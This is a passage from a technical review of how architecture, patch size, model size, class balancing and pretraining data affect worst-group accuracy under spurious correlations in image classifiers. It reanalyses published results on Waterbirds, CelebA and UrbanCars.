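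The 94.1% figure has since appeared without its task definition. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) lists it as the ERM baseline for ViT-B/16 in a column headed "CelebA", with the same standard deviation of 0.51. Most readers would assume the task is classifying blond hair and conclude that a ViT-B/16 with ordinary training nearly solves it, when the model actually does poorly on that task.

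Comparing the papers' scores for a shared baseline is a quick way to catch such mismatches. If an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 44% in one paper and a near-equivalent scores 91% in another, the papers' other scores on that benchmark are not comparable either. The same two networks scored 68.9% and 63.5% on Waterbirds, so comparing the two papers there is more reasonable, though still imprecise.

### Matched tests from 2025 and 2026

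Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025, *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*) came closest to a matched comparison of architectures. They fine-tuned eight networks on Waterbirds, each with 20 to 30 million parameters and pretrained on ImageNet-1k. They searched the same grid of training settings for each network and averaged the results over 16 seeds.

| Network | Family | Waterbirds WGA |
|---|---|---|
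| Swin-T | Transformer | 52.1% |
| ConvNeXtV2-T | Convolutional | 51.9% |
| DeiT3-S | Transformer | 51.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 47.7% |
| ViT-S | Transformer | 43.7% |
| Hiera-T | Transformer | 43.6% |
| BiT-S | Convolutional | 42.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 34.4% |

The best transformer and the best convolutional network are 0.2 points apart. The transformers average 3.6 points more, mostly because the ResNet-50, the oldest design in the table, lowers the convolutional average. Swin-T also counts against the attention explanation, because it computes attention within small windows instead of across the whole image and still has the highest score. Zhang and colleagues report consistent results on CelebA.

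All eight scores are low for Waterbirds. Zhang and colleagues were studying attacks that reveal whether an image was in the training set, and these experiments train models on half of the data, which would leave about 28 training images of waterbirds on land. Zhang and colleagues also chose training settings that avoid overfitting, which may have lowered WGA further. The ranking could change with the full training set.

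The models also differ in pretraining recipe. DeiT3-S and ViT-S have the same architecture, but DeiT3-S scored 7.8 points higher. The recipe alone can therefore matter more than the choice between a transformer and a convolutional network.

Zhang and colleagues criticize the earlier comparison by Ghosal and colleagues because DeiT's pretraining used much heavier data augmentation than BiT's. That would normally favour DeiT, yet DeiT-S trailed BiT-R50x1 by 17 points in that comparison. In Zhang and colleagues' results, DeiT3-S leads BiT-S by 9 points. They attribute their higher DeiT score to better tuning, but DeiT3 is a later recipe than the one Ghosal and colleagues used, so some of the improvement may come from pretraining.

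Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, fine-tuned four smaller networks on versions of Waterbirds and CelebA with and without a spurious correlation, then tested them on data without the correlation. When about 99.6% of training backgrounds matched the bird, the test error on Waterbirds was 10.9% for ConvNeXt-T, 18.2% for ResNet-18, 19.9% for the transformer DeiT-Ti and 25.3% for VGG-11. ConvNeXt-T and VGG-11, which had the lowest and highest errors, are both convolutional. On CelebA, all four networks had errors between 19.4% and 21.3%. The networks differ in size, and the errors are averages, so these results complement WGA results but can't replace them.

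Tsoy and Konstantinov found that convolutional networks generally encoded the spurious feature in later layers than the transformer did. They trained pairs of networks in parallel, showing some layers data with the correlation and others data without it. The best layers to freeze during fine-tuning may therefore depend on the architecture.

Tests on small, simple images also give conflicting results about which family is better. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) found that transformers were the most prone to shortcuts and convolutional networks the least on four datasets, including handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), small networks of both kinds learned to classify shapes whose texture usually matched the class. When texture and shape conflicted, accuracy was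 5.6% for the convolutional network and 3.8% for the transformer. Starting the convolutional network's training with random textures raised its accuracy to 81.2%, so the order of the training data mattered far more than the architecture.

### Patch size and resolution

Within the transformer family, the number of tokens may matter more. An image of width $R$ cut into patches of width $P$ gives $(R/P)^2$ tokens. At 224 pixels, 16-pixel patches give 196 tokens and 32-pixel patches give 49. In their zero-shot tests, Sarridis and colleagues found seven cases where they could compare the two patch sizes with the same model family and training data, all using base-sized image encoders. The last two columns give the change in points from 16-pixel to 32-pixel patches.

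| Model and training data | UrbanCars WGA, 16 px | UrbanCars WGA, 32 px | Change, UrbanCars | Change, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, OpenAI-400M | 51.2% | 29.6% | −21.6 | +3.6 |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP-400M | 71.2% | 54.4% | −16.8 | +0.5 |
| CLIP, LAION-400M | 66.4% | 52.0% | −14.4 | +4.5 |
| CLIP, CommonCrawl-2.5B | 70.8% | 69.2% | −1.6 | +7.0 |
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 67.2% | 66.0% | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| SigLIP2, WebLI-10B | 80.4% | 79.2% | −1.2 | −0.1 |
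| CLIP, DataComp-1B | 61.2% | 70.4% | +9.2 | −3.4 |

Larger patches lowered UrbanCars WGA by 6.8 points on average and raised CelebA WGA by 1.6. The UrbanCars drop was 14 to 22 points in the three pairs trained on about 400 million images, and less than 2 points in the three trained on two billion or more. A larger training set may make up for coarser patches, though seven pairs are too few to establish this. Even if patch size had no effect, at least six of seven pairs would change in the same direction about one time in eight.

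The DataComp-1B pair is probably not a clean comparison of patch sizes, because its two models may also differ in something else. In this pair, the model with larger patches is 4.5 points more accurate on ImageNet, whereas in the other six pairs it is 4 to 6 points less accurate.

Higher resolution also produces more tokens. Across 25 matched comparisons, it raised UrbanCars WGA by 3.4 points on average and left CelebA WGA almost unchanged (−0.3). On UrbanCars, going from 256 to 384 pixels added 9.8 points on average, but going from 224 to 384 added nothing. These two averages come from different models, so neither is a good predictor of what a particular backbone would gain.

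One hypothesis is that smaller patches help when the core feature occupies a small part of the image. In UrbanCars, a 32-pixel patch is more likely than a smaller one to contain both the car and the background or added object, which could make them harder to separate. In CelebA, the face fills most of the image, so smaller patches would do little to separate hair from cues to gender. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that the effect may depend on whether the images are close-ups or scenes. Researchers could test the hypothesis on UrbanCars by shrinking the car and checking whether the disadvantage of larger patches grows.

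The drop in ImageNet accuracy suggests another explanation, that models with 32-pixel patches may simply be worse at recognizing cars. The background-swap test on UrbanCars would help distinguish the two explanations.

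## Comparing model sizes

Larger backbones usually reach a higher WGA after fine-tuning if the class-balancing method suits the data. Size barely predicts zero-shot WGA on UrbanCars, where the background and the added object can both point to the wrong class. Two early papers seemed to disagree about whether size helps or hurts, mainly because they enlarged different parts of the classifier and trained it differently.

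### The early disagreement

In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues reported that overparameterized models, which are well beyond the size needed to classify every training image correctly, do worse on the worst group. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, found that larger models do no worse and sometimes do better. The table shows the worst-group errors from the 2020 experiments converted to WGA.

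| | Sagawa and colleagues | Pham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Loss reweighted by group | ERM |
| What grew on Waterbirds | A classifier on a fixed ResNet-18 | The network itself, for example from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152 |
| What grew on CelebA | The width of a small ResNet-10 | The network itself, as on Waterbirds |
| Effect on Waterbirds WGA | Fell from 73.4% to 57.6% or less | Rose with pretraining, flat without |
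| Effect on CelebA WGA | Fell from 74.4% to below 40% | Flat |

On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues kept the backbone fixed and varied the size of the classifier on top of it. They passed each image through the same pretrained ResNet-18 to get a feature vector $x$, multiplied it by a random matrix $W$ and set negative values to zero. They then trained a logistic regression on the result, $\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$, varying the number of rows in $W$ from 1 to 10,000. The best model used 90 rows. The experiment doesn't show whether downloading a larger backbone would help.

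They also used group labels in training. Their objective divides each example's loss $\ell$ by the share $\hat p_g$ of its group in the training set:

$$\hat{\mathcal{R}}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell(w; x_i, y_i)$$

On Waterbirds, the loss for a waterbird on land gets a weight of about 86, and the loss for a landbird on land gets about 1.4. A small model can't memorize the 56 waterbirds on land, so relying on the background would give it a very high weighted loss, and it has to use the bird instead. A large model can memorize all 56, which brings their losses so close to zero that multiplying them by 86 makes little difference.

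Simulations by Sagawa and colleagues support this explanation. They generated 3,000 examples with 100 core and 100 spurious dimensions, made the core dimensions much noisier, and let the spurious feature match the class in 90% of examples. A small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at about 55%. When they replaced the spurious feature with noise or made the groups equally large, a large model did best. Increasing model size raised worst-group error only when the groups were unequal enough and the spurious feature was informative enough relative to the core feature.

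Pham and colleagues varied the depth and width of several convolutional networks and of BERT. They trained the models with ERM until they fitted almost all the training data, and averaged the errors over the last ten epochs. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had about 18% less worst-group error than a pretrained ResNet-18. Larger pretrained BERT models also did better on MultiNLI. Size had almost no effect on two CelebA tasks. Networks trained from scratch did not improve with size on any dataset.

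The results are compatible. Sagawa and colleagues also tried ERM and found poor worst-group error at every size, so in that setting there was little room for a larger model to do worse. When Pham and colleagues repeated the 2020 design with ERM, worst-group error on Waterbirds fell as the number of random features grew, then stayed near 50% beyond about 1,000 features. Larger pretrained ResNets probably helped because pretraining gave them better features for recognizing birds. Later summaries can blur the distinction between the two designs. For instance, *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2020 result as a finding about ERM with imbalanced classes.

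Much of the harm seems to come from the last step of classification rather than the features. Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, found that larger models can improve both average and worst-case accuracy if the experimenter corrects them after training. They proposed either retraining the last layer on the learned features or moving the decision threshold between the classes.

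### Size and class balancing

LaBonte and colleagues tested model size by fine-tuning whole pretrained networks without group labels, the setting closest to ordinary practice. They found that larger models improve WGA only with suitable class balancing, which means training on equal numbers of examples from each class. Balancing classes is easier than balancing groups because it requires only class labels.

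The experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA used six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, from 3.4 to 88 million parameters, all pretrained on ImageNet-1k. The experiments on MultiNLI and CivilComments used five sizes of BERT, from 4.4 to 109 million parameters. The task in CivilComments is to detect toxic online comments, and the spurious feature is any mention of a group such as women or Muslims. Every model was trained to completion, with three random seeds.

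With suitable balancing, scaling up improved WGA by as much as 12 points among models that fitted all their training data and by as much as 40 points among those that didn't. BERT didn't fully fit MultiNLI at any size, and its WGA there rose strongly with size. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, WGA stayed flat or fell as the models grew, with the worst declines on CivilComments. Average accuracy rose with size either way, so it did not reflect these declines.

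The best way to balance the classes depends on where the small groups are. LaBonte and colleagues compared these methods:

- Subsetting removes examples from the larger class until the classes are equal. On CelebA, this keeps all 1,387 blond men and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. On Waterbirds, it removes about 70% of the landbirds, which leaves about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water.
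- Upsampling keeps all the data but draws examples from the smaller class more often. Upweighting multiplies their loss instead. Both can work early in training, but on CelebA and CivilComments WGA then collapsed, probably because the models memorized the rare examples they saw so often.
- Mixture balancing removes part of the larger class and upsamples the smaller class to make up the remaining difference.

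With the largest ConvNeXt-V2 and BERT models, mixture balancing had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%), while subsetting had the highest on CelebA (74.1%). LaBonte and colleagues also showed that an engineer can choose the method without group labels, because selecting by worst-class accuracy led to the same method as selecting by worst-group accuracy on all three datasets.

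They then repeated Pham and colleagues' ResNet experiments with and without balancing. On Waterbirds, balancing greatly increased the benefit of size for both linear probes and full fine-tuning. On CelebA, it raised WGA at every size, but larger ResNets still did no better than smaller ones, even though larger ConvNeXt-V2 models outperformed smaller ones. The benefit of size on CelebA therefore depends on the model family, and a result for ResNets may not apply to newer networks.

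This study covers a narrow range of backbones compared with those now available. Its largest image model has 88 million parameters, and all the image models were pretrained on the same 1.3 million photographs. It also used the same fine-tuning settings for every size, which may have favoured some sizes. A 12-point gain is nevertheless far larger than the sampling error on Waterbirds, where the test set has 642 waterbirds on land.

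### Zero-shot use and better features

Class balancing isn't available in zero-shot classification, because there is no downstream training. In *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) examined whether larger models are more robust there. They compared three sizes of CLIP on Waterbirds and eight sizes of the language model Pythia, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on CivilComments and MultiNLI. They measured robustness by the gap between average accuracy and WGA.

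The gap between average accuracy and WGA stayed the same or widened as the models and their pretraining datasets grew. The largest CLIP model, a ViT-L/14, averaged 92.0% on Waterbirds but had a WGA of 59.4%. When prompts described the background instead of the bird, its WGA was 90.6%, and the gap for this task shrank with scale.

WGA can still rise when the gap stays constant. If average accuracy rises by 3 points and the gap doesn't change, WGA also rises by 3 points. So these results rule out a disproportionate benefit for the worst group, but the worst group may still benefit.

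Setlur and colleagues extend their conclusion to few-shot use, in which the model also sees a few labelled examples, but the evidence for this is weaker. When they gave language models 128 examples in the prompt, average accuracy rose, but worst-group accuracy barely changed on CivilComments and fell on MultiNLI. This test compared ways of using a model and did not vary its size.

They also trained linear probes on the frozen CLIP features with group DRO, and both average accuracy and WGA improved with scale. The larger models' features therefore made the classes easier to separate in every group, but classification with text prompts did not benefit from this. On Waterbirds, a probe on a large CLIP model reached a WGA of 70.7% with ERM and 93.2% with group DRO.

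A simplified model of CLIP's pretraining shows how prompts can fail in this way. Let the class $y$ and the background $c$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, and let them agree with probability $p$. Each image contains a noisy core feature and a noise-free spurious feature:

$$x_r \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_r^2), \qquad x_c = c$$

Every caption names either the class or the background. If $p$ is close to 1, the images captioned "waterbird" are almost the same as those captioned "water", so the best text encoder gives both captions the same embedding. The image encoder gives more weight to the less noisy feature, which is the background. Setlur and colleagues proved that if the core feature is noisy enough, the zero-shot classifier does worse than chance on the worst group even with unlimited pretraining data.

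The proof assumes that the correlation in pretraining is as strong as in the benchmark and that both encoders are linear. Real captions are more varied, and the CLIP model's 59.4% is above chance. The proof makes it plausible that more data of the same kind wouldn't help, but it isn't directly about model size.

*From What to How* (2025) found a clearer benefit of size. It measured how well CLIP models separate real pictures of an ImageNet class from pictures that show only a spurious cue, partly using 50 of the features that Neuhaus and colleagues had identified. Larger CLIP variants consistently had a higher AUC. As with Spurious ImageNet, a model can have a high AUC and still make many wrong predictions. WGA counts these errors, which may be one reason the two measures give different results about size.

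### The 194-model comparison

The widest test of model size is a zero-shot study by Sarridis and colleagues, which covers 194 models from OpenCLIP, a public library of image-text models. They left out only two of the library's models, which were too large for their hardware. The 194 models have between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters, belong to 16 families, and were trained on 24 datasets between them. Of these models, 85 are standard CLIP vision transformers. Sarridis and colleagues ran every model at its native image resolution and with the same prompts, such as "a photo of a person with golden hair" for CelebA.

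The rank correlation between parameter count and accuracy was 0.68 on ImageNet, while for WGA it was 0.48 on CelebA and 0.05 on UrbanCars. With 194 models, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.09 to 0.19, so the data are consistent with no relationship or a weak one. The amount of training data predicted WGA on UrbanCars better, with a correlation of 0.41.

Model size varies with other design choices in this collection, so these correlations do not isolate its effect. Larger models tend to be trained on more data, and some use smaller patches. The parameter counts also appear to include the text encoder, so a multilingual model with a large vocabulary could count as large without having a larger image encoder. When Sarridis and colleagues considered only models trained on filtered or curated data, the correlation on UrbanCars was still only 0.10.

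They therefore found 11 series in which the models share a family, training dataset, resolution and patch size, and differ only in the size of the vision transformer. On average, scaling up raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered CelebA WGA by 0.6 points and UrbanCars WGA by 4.2. The table shows the changes from the smallest model to the largest in each series. The sizes run from B (base) through L, H and g to bigG, and CLIPA is a version of CLIP that takes less compute to train.

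| Model and training data | Image width | Sizes | UrbanCars WGA (%) | Change, UrbanCars | Change, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 224 | L, H, g, bigG | 72.8, 48.8, 70.0, 78.4 | +5.6 | +4.3 |
| CLIP, CommonCrawl-2.5B | 224 | L, H, bigG | 48.0, 26.8, 55.6 | +7.6 | −5.5 |
| CLIPA, DataComp-1B | 224 | L, H, bigG | 52.8, 79.2, 58.4 | +5.6 | −1.5 |
| CLIPA, DataComp-1B | 336 | L, H, bigG | 58.4, 78.4, 58.4 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
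| CLIP, MetaCLIP2-2.5B | 224 | H, bigG | 46.1, 52.0 | +5.9 | +3.1 |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP2-2.5B | 378 | H, bigG | 76.8, 31.2 | −45.6 | +1.6 |
| SigLIP, WebLI-10B | 256 | B, L | 61.6, 36.8 | −24.8 | −0.7 |
| SigLIP, WebLI-10B | 384 | B, L | 67.2, 56.8 | −10.4 | −3.1 |
| SigLIP2, WebLI-10B | 256 | B, L, g | 82.4, 34.4, 50.4 | −32.0 | −0.8 |
| SigLIP2, WebLI-10B | 384 | B, L, g | 78.4, 38.4, 73.6 | −4.8 | −0.9 |
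| SigLIP2, WebLI-10B | 512 | B, L | 77.6, 52.0 | −25.6 | −1.1 |

### The average loss on UrbanCars

The average of −4.2 points is weak evidence that larger models are less robust. It comes from comparing all 26 possible pairs of models within the 11 series. These pairs are not independent, because each model in a longer series appears in several of them.

Counting all pairs also weights the series unevenly. The four-model LAION-2B series supplies six of the 26 comparisons, while a two-model series supplies one. In a three-model series with scores $a$, $b$ and $c$, the middle model has no effect on the total:

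$$(b-a) + (c-a) + (c-b) = 2(c-a)$$

The SigLIP2 series at 256 pixels would therefore contribute the same amount if its L model had scored 80% instead of 34.4%. The overall average is −4.2, but it would be −7.4 without the LAION-2B series, or −2.6 without the single MetaCLIP2 pair at 378 pixels.

A simpler method compares only the smallest and largest model in each series. The average change is −10.8 points, but the median is −4.8. If the 11 series were independent, the 95% interval for the average would run from about −23 to +2. The real uncertainty is greater because several series share a training dataset.

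The loss is concentrated in a few families. All five SigLIP and SigLIP2 series fall, by 19.5 points on average. Of the other six series, four rise by 5.6 to 7.6 points, one is unchanged, and one falls by 45.6 points. Across the 17 pairs outside the SigLIP families, scaling up raises UrbanCars WGA by 1.5 points on average.

Size itself does not seem to be the problem, even within the SigLIP families. WGA drops from B to L in all five series, then recovers by 16.0 and 35.2 points in the two that include the larger g model. A SigLIP model larger than L scored 86.4% at 384 pixels, though it isn't in the series because it has 14-pixel patches. The L models may have a weakness that comes from their training runs or from how they respond to the prompts.

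The two MetaCLIP2 series also suggest that size isn't the main cause. At 224 pixels, bigG scored 5.9 points higher than H, but at 378 pixels it scored 45.6 points lower, even though the training data and the two sizes were the same in both comparisons. The 224-pixel comparison is less certain because H's score of 46.1% may be an average over several versions of the model. A single model's score on 125 images would be a multiple of 0.8%, and 46.1% isn't.

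Sampling error can't explain changes this large. *Inference Dynamics* gives the size of the UrbanCars test set as 1,000 images, or 125 per group if the groups are equal. Two models with a WGA near 50% would then have to differ by about 12 points for the gap to be significant at the 5% level. In the table, 15 of the 18 changes from one size to the next exceed this. Eight of the 18 are increases and ten are decreases, and the average absolute change is about 25 points.

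A single checkpoint (one published set of trained weights) is a poor guide to the effect of size. Comparing only the B and L models of SigLIP2 at 256 pixels would suggest that scaling up loses 48 points, while comparing only L and g would suggest that it gains 16. To measure the effect of size, researchers would have to train several models of each size from different random seeds, which is expensive for models that learn from billions of images.

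### Conflicting cues and other prompts

Sarridis and colleagues also measured how the correlation between model size and accuracy varies with the spurious features in the image. On UrbanCars, the correlation was 0.52 for images where both the background and the co-occurring object matched the class. It was 0.49 when only the background conflicted with the class, 0.25 when only the object did, and 0.16 when both did. The correlation between training-data size and accuracy stayed between 0.50 and 0.61 across these groups.

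They suggest that larger models get better at using context, which helps when the context matches the class but is unreliable when it doesn't. The pattern fits this, but all four correlations are positive. If larger models relied more on context and less on the car, their accuracy should fall on images where both cues conflict with the class, but it tends to rise slightly. A more cautious reading is that larger models are better at recognizing cars in general and gain least where the context is misleading. The drop is sharper for conflicting objects than for conflicting backgrounds, which also suggests that added objects are harder for large models to ignore.

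Prompt wording may account for some of the erratic scores. If a checkpoint rates every image as slightly too similar to the urban prompts, accuracy falls in the four country groups and rises in the four urban ones. WGA then drops even if the model relies on the background no more than before. Several scores in the table are well below 50%, so those checkpoints misclassified most of their worst group. Both a misplaced threshold and strong reliance on the cues could contribute to this.

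Sarridis and colleagues checked their results with the 80 standard ImageNet prompt templates, such as "a bad photo of the [class]". The correlation between model size and WGA was almost unchanged on CelebA, at 0.49, but rose from 0.05 to 0.19 on UrbanCars. Size still predicted ImageNet accuracy much better than UrbanCars WGA. But a correlation of 0.19 across 194 models is significant at the 1% level by their own test, so the claim that size is irrelevant on UrbanCars depends on the prompts.

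A direct check would be to move each model's threshold until both classes have the same accuracy, then compare WGA again. This requires labelled images but no retraining. If SigLIP2's L models recovered most of the 26 to 48 points by which they trail the B models, the prompts would be the main cause of the gap. If they didn't, reliance on the background and the object would be the more likely cause.

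## Comparing pretraining data and objectives

Changing the pretraining data can move a backbone's WGA by more than 20 points even when the architecture stays the same. But neither the size of a dataset nor its curation (how its makers chose which images and captions to keep) reliably predicts whether WGA will rise or fall. There is less evidence on pretraining objectives, the tasks a network learns to solve in pretraining. In a test with a fixed architecture and dataset, supervised pretraining did slightly better than three self-supervised methods.

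### Why data and objectives are hard to separate

Laboratories tend to release a new dataset, a new training method and a new model together. Among the 194 image-text models that Sarridis and colleagues tested zero-shot, several datasets therefore belong to one group of models:

| Training data | Models trained on it | UrbanCars WGA, dataset average | UrbanCars WGA, model average |
|---|---|---|---|
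| DFNDR-2B | Mostly or only MobileCLIP2 | 78.7% | 80.1% |
| MetaCLIP-5.4B | Perception Encoder (PE) | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| WebLI-10B | SigLIP, SigLIP2, NLLB-SigLIP | 63.2% | 63.2% |

The README of OpenCLIP's *open clip torch* library lists MetaCLIP-5.4B as the training data of a PE model, and the averages for the dataset and the PE family are identical on all three benchmarks. Weighting the three SigLIP families by their numbers of models gives exactly the averages for WebLI-10B, so the collection has no model that combines WebLI-10B with CLIP's objective.

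The two objectives are similar but not the same. Take a training batch of matching images and captions, and let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$. CLIP has to pick out the right caption for each image from the whole batch:

$$\ell_i^{\mathrm{CLIP}} = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a learned constant, and a matching term picks out the right image for each caption. SigLIP instead decides separately whether each image and caption belong together:

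$$\ell_{ij}^{\mathrm{SigLIP}} = -\log \sigma\left(m_{ij}(t\,s_{ij} + b)\right)$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is 1 for a matching pair and −1 otherwise, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $t$ and $b$ are learned. Both losses reward any cue that helps match a picture to its caption, so both can reward attention to the water behind a duck.

Cleaner tests change only the pretraining data. Salman and colleagues did this by adding a yellow square to the pretraining images. For supervised models, the ImageNet-21k results on Spurious ImageNet come fairly close to such a test. For image-text models, the best available evidence comes from comparing checkpoints of the same architecture.

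### Dataset size

Across the 194 models, training-set size had a rank correlation of 0.59 with accuracy on ImageNet, 0.57 with worst-group accuracy (WGA) on CelebA and 0.41 with WGA on UrbanCars. With the 80 ImageNet prompt templates, these correlations were 0.53, 0.52 and 0.49. On UrbanCars, the choice of prompts therefore affects WGA's correlation with training-set size less than its correlation with model size.

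The sample is smaller than the number of models suggests, though, because they share only 24 training datasets. Sarridis and colleagues report averages for the 19 datasets with at least three models each. The table shows most of these averages, along with the standard deviation across models for UrbanCars.

| Training data | Selection of the data | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA WGA | UrbanCars WGA |
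|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFNDR-2B | Learned filter, then reinforcement | 78.4% | 78.0% | 78.7% ± 5.0 |
| DFN-5B | Learned filter | 83.4% | 86.2% | 77.0% ± 10.1 |
| MetaCLIP-5.4B | Balanced by metadata | 74.1% | 72.3% | 70.2% ± 6.3 |
| WebLI-10B | Multilingual web crawl | 75.9% | 84.7% | 63.2% ± 17.8 |
| DFN-2B | Learned filter | 79.9% | 73.3% | 62.8% ± 10.8 |
| LAION-2B | Loose filter | 71.8% | 76.0% | 62.2% ± 16.2 |
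| DataComp-1B | Filtered by CLIP similarity | 77.3% | 81.1% | 62.0% ± 9.2 |
| CommonPool-1B | Described as unfiltered | 54.0% | 52.7% | 62.0% ± 7.7 |
| CommonPool-12.8B | Described as unfiltered | 74.7% | 82.1% | 60.8% ± 7.2 |
| LAION-400M | Loose filter | 67.4% | 79.0% | 60.3% ± 8.8 |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | Described as unfiltered | 75.0% | 77.7% | 54.1% ± 18.7 |
| MetaCLIP2-2.5B | Balanced by metadata | 77.4% | 84.2% | 49.7% ± 17.3 |
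| OpenAI-400M | Curated by OpenAI, not public | 65.2% | 70.6% | 48.7% ± 15.6 |
| MetaCLIP-400M | Balanced by metadata | 69.1% | 74.7% | 47.5% ± 25.4 |
| CommonPool-128M | Described as unfiltered | 23.8% | 40.6% | 40.7% ± 3.6 |
| CommonPool-13M | Described as unfiltered | 3.8% | 44.4% | 21.2% ± 8.2 |

Much of the correlation between dataset size and WGA comes from very small datasets. Across all 19 averages, the rank correlation is 0.66 on CelebA and 0.63 on UrbanCars. Without the three datasets that have fewer than 400 million pairs, it falls to 0.43 and 0.38, and neither value is significant at the 5% level with 16 datasets.

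The models at the bottom of the table are also weak classifiers in general. Those trained on CommonPool-13M recognize only 3.8% of ImageNet pictures, so their low WGA probably comes less from spurious reliance than from a general inability to tell cars apart. Someone choosing among current backbones will rarely consider a model this weak.

The four CommonPool datasets come from the same source, but average WGA changes differently with dataset size on the two benchmarks. From 128 million to 1 billion pairs, UrbanCars WGA rises by 21 points and CelebA WGA by 12. From 1 billion to 12.8 billion, UrbanCars WGA stays about the same while CelebA WGA rises by another 29 points. Larger models and longer training probably contribute to these gains too.

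Two pairs of datasets allow a closer comparison at a fixed architecture: LAION-400M with LAION-2B, and MetaCLIP-400M with CommonCrawl-2.5B. CommonCrawl-2.5B is probably also a MetaCLIP dataset, as explained below. The table gives the change in points from the smaller to the larger dataset in each pair.

| Larger dataset | Image encoder | Change, UrbanCars WGA | Change, CelebA WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
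| LAION-2B | ViT-B/32 | +14.0 | −1.6 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-B/16 | +0.8 | +3.7 |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | ViT-B/32 | +14.8 | +5.6 |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | ViT-B/16 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

Pretraining on five or six times as much data raised UrbanCars WGA by about 14 points with 32-pixel patches but made almost no difference with 16-pixel patches. On CelebA, all of the changes are within sampling error.

Even these pairs differ in more than the number of distinct images. Judging by their OpenCLIP names, one LAION-400M checkpoint was trained on about 13 billion examples (32 passes through the data), and the LAION-2B checkpoint with ViT-B/32 was trained on 34 billion. Some of the gain could therefore come from longer training.

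### The 25-point claim for curation

Sarridis and colleagues report that curated data can raise WGA by up to 25 points, based on UrbanCars results of 78.7% for DFNDR-2B and 54.1% for CommonCrawl-2.5B. They describe the two datasets as similar in size, the first curated and the second unfiltered, and attribute the gap to curation alone. The comparison doesn't support that attribution, for several reasons.

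The CommonCrawl-2.5B models probably had curated training data too. OpenCLIP's documentation page *list pretrained* describes the checkpoints named "metaclip_400m" and "fullcc" as MetaCLIP weights. A copy of the library's model list on Hugging Face links "metaclip_fullcc" to a file in a MetaCLIP folder, and that file's name ends in "fullcc2.5b". MetaCLIP models are trained on image-text pairs selected from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and balanced with the help of metadata. If these are the models in the study, the 25-point gap is between models trained on two curated datasets.

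The models trained on the two datasets also differ. The DFNDR-2B averages are within 1.4 points of the MobileCLIP2 averages on every benchmark, so most or all of the DFNDR-2B models are MobileCLIP2 models. The CommonCrawl-2.5B average comes from standard CLIP vision transformers of very different sizes. Its two base-sized models are only about 9 points below the DFNDR-2B average, so the three larger ones account for most of the gap.

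DFNDR-2B also involves more than curation. A learned network first selects image-text pairs, as for DFN-2B. Reinforcement then adds material from other models, such as synthetic captions and stronger models' embeddings of each image. Training on these embeddings changes the objective as well as the data. DFN-2B, which has a learned filter but no reinforcement, averaged 62.8%, almost the same as the loosely filtered LAION-2B at 62.2%.

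A better comparison uses the five CLIP image encoders that have scores for both LAION-2B and CommonCrawl-2.5B:

| Image encoder | UrbanCars WGA, LAION-2B | UrbanCars WGA, CommonCrawl-2.5B | CelebA WGA, LAION-2B | CelebA WGA, CommonCrawl-2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 66.0% | 69.2% | 80.3% | 76.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.2% | 70.8% | 81.1% | 69.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | 72.8% | 48.0% | 83.3% | 84.4% |
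| ViT-H/14 | 48.8% | 26.8% | 84.4% | 79.2% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 78.4% | 55.6% | 87.6% | 78.9% |
| Average | 66.6% | 54.1% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

On average, the models trained on LAION-2B are 12.6 points better on UrbanCars and 5.7 points better on CelebA than those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B. If CommonCrawl-2.5B is MetaCLIP's dataset, the more heavily curated data gave worse results. The CommonCrawl-2.5B models are still slightly more accurate on ImageNet at all five sizes, so ImageNet accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

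The gap also varies with the model. Pretraining on either dataset gives about equal results on UrbanCars for the base-sized encoders, but LAION-2B is 22 to 25 points ahead for each of the larger ones. Five pairs are too few to establish a pattern, and the two groups may differ in training length or in how prompt wording affects them.

Comparisons at 400 million pairs are similarly mixed. With ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 respectively, MetaCLIP-400M scored 2.4 and 4.8 points higher than the loosely filtered LAION-400M on UrbanCars, but 11.1 and 7.1 points lower on CelebA. MetaCLIP's data selection was designed to reproduce the distribution of OpenAI's data, yet the two MetaCLIP models scored 24.8 and 20.0 points higher on UrbanCars than OpenAI's.

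The evidence for a real benefit is strongest for DFN-5B. Its ViT-H/14 scored 84.8% on UrbanCars, compared with 48.8% for the same encoder trained on LAION-2B, and it also did better on CelebA and ImageNet. But DFN-5B is also larger than LAION-2B. At a higher resolution of 378 pixels, a ViT-H/14 trained on MetaCLIP2-2.5B came within 1.6 points of the DFN-5B model on UrbanCars.

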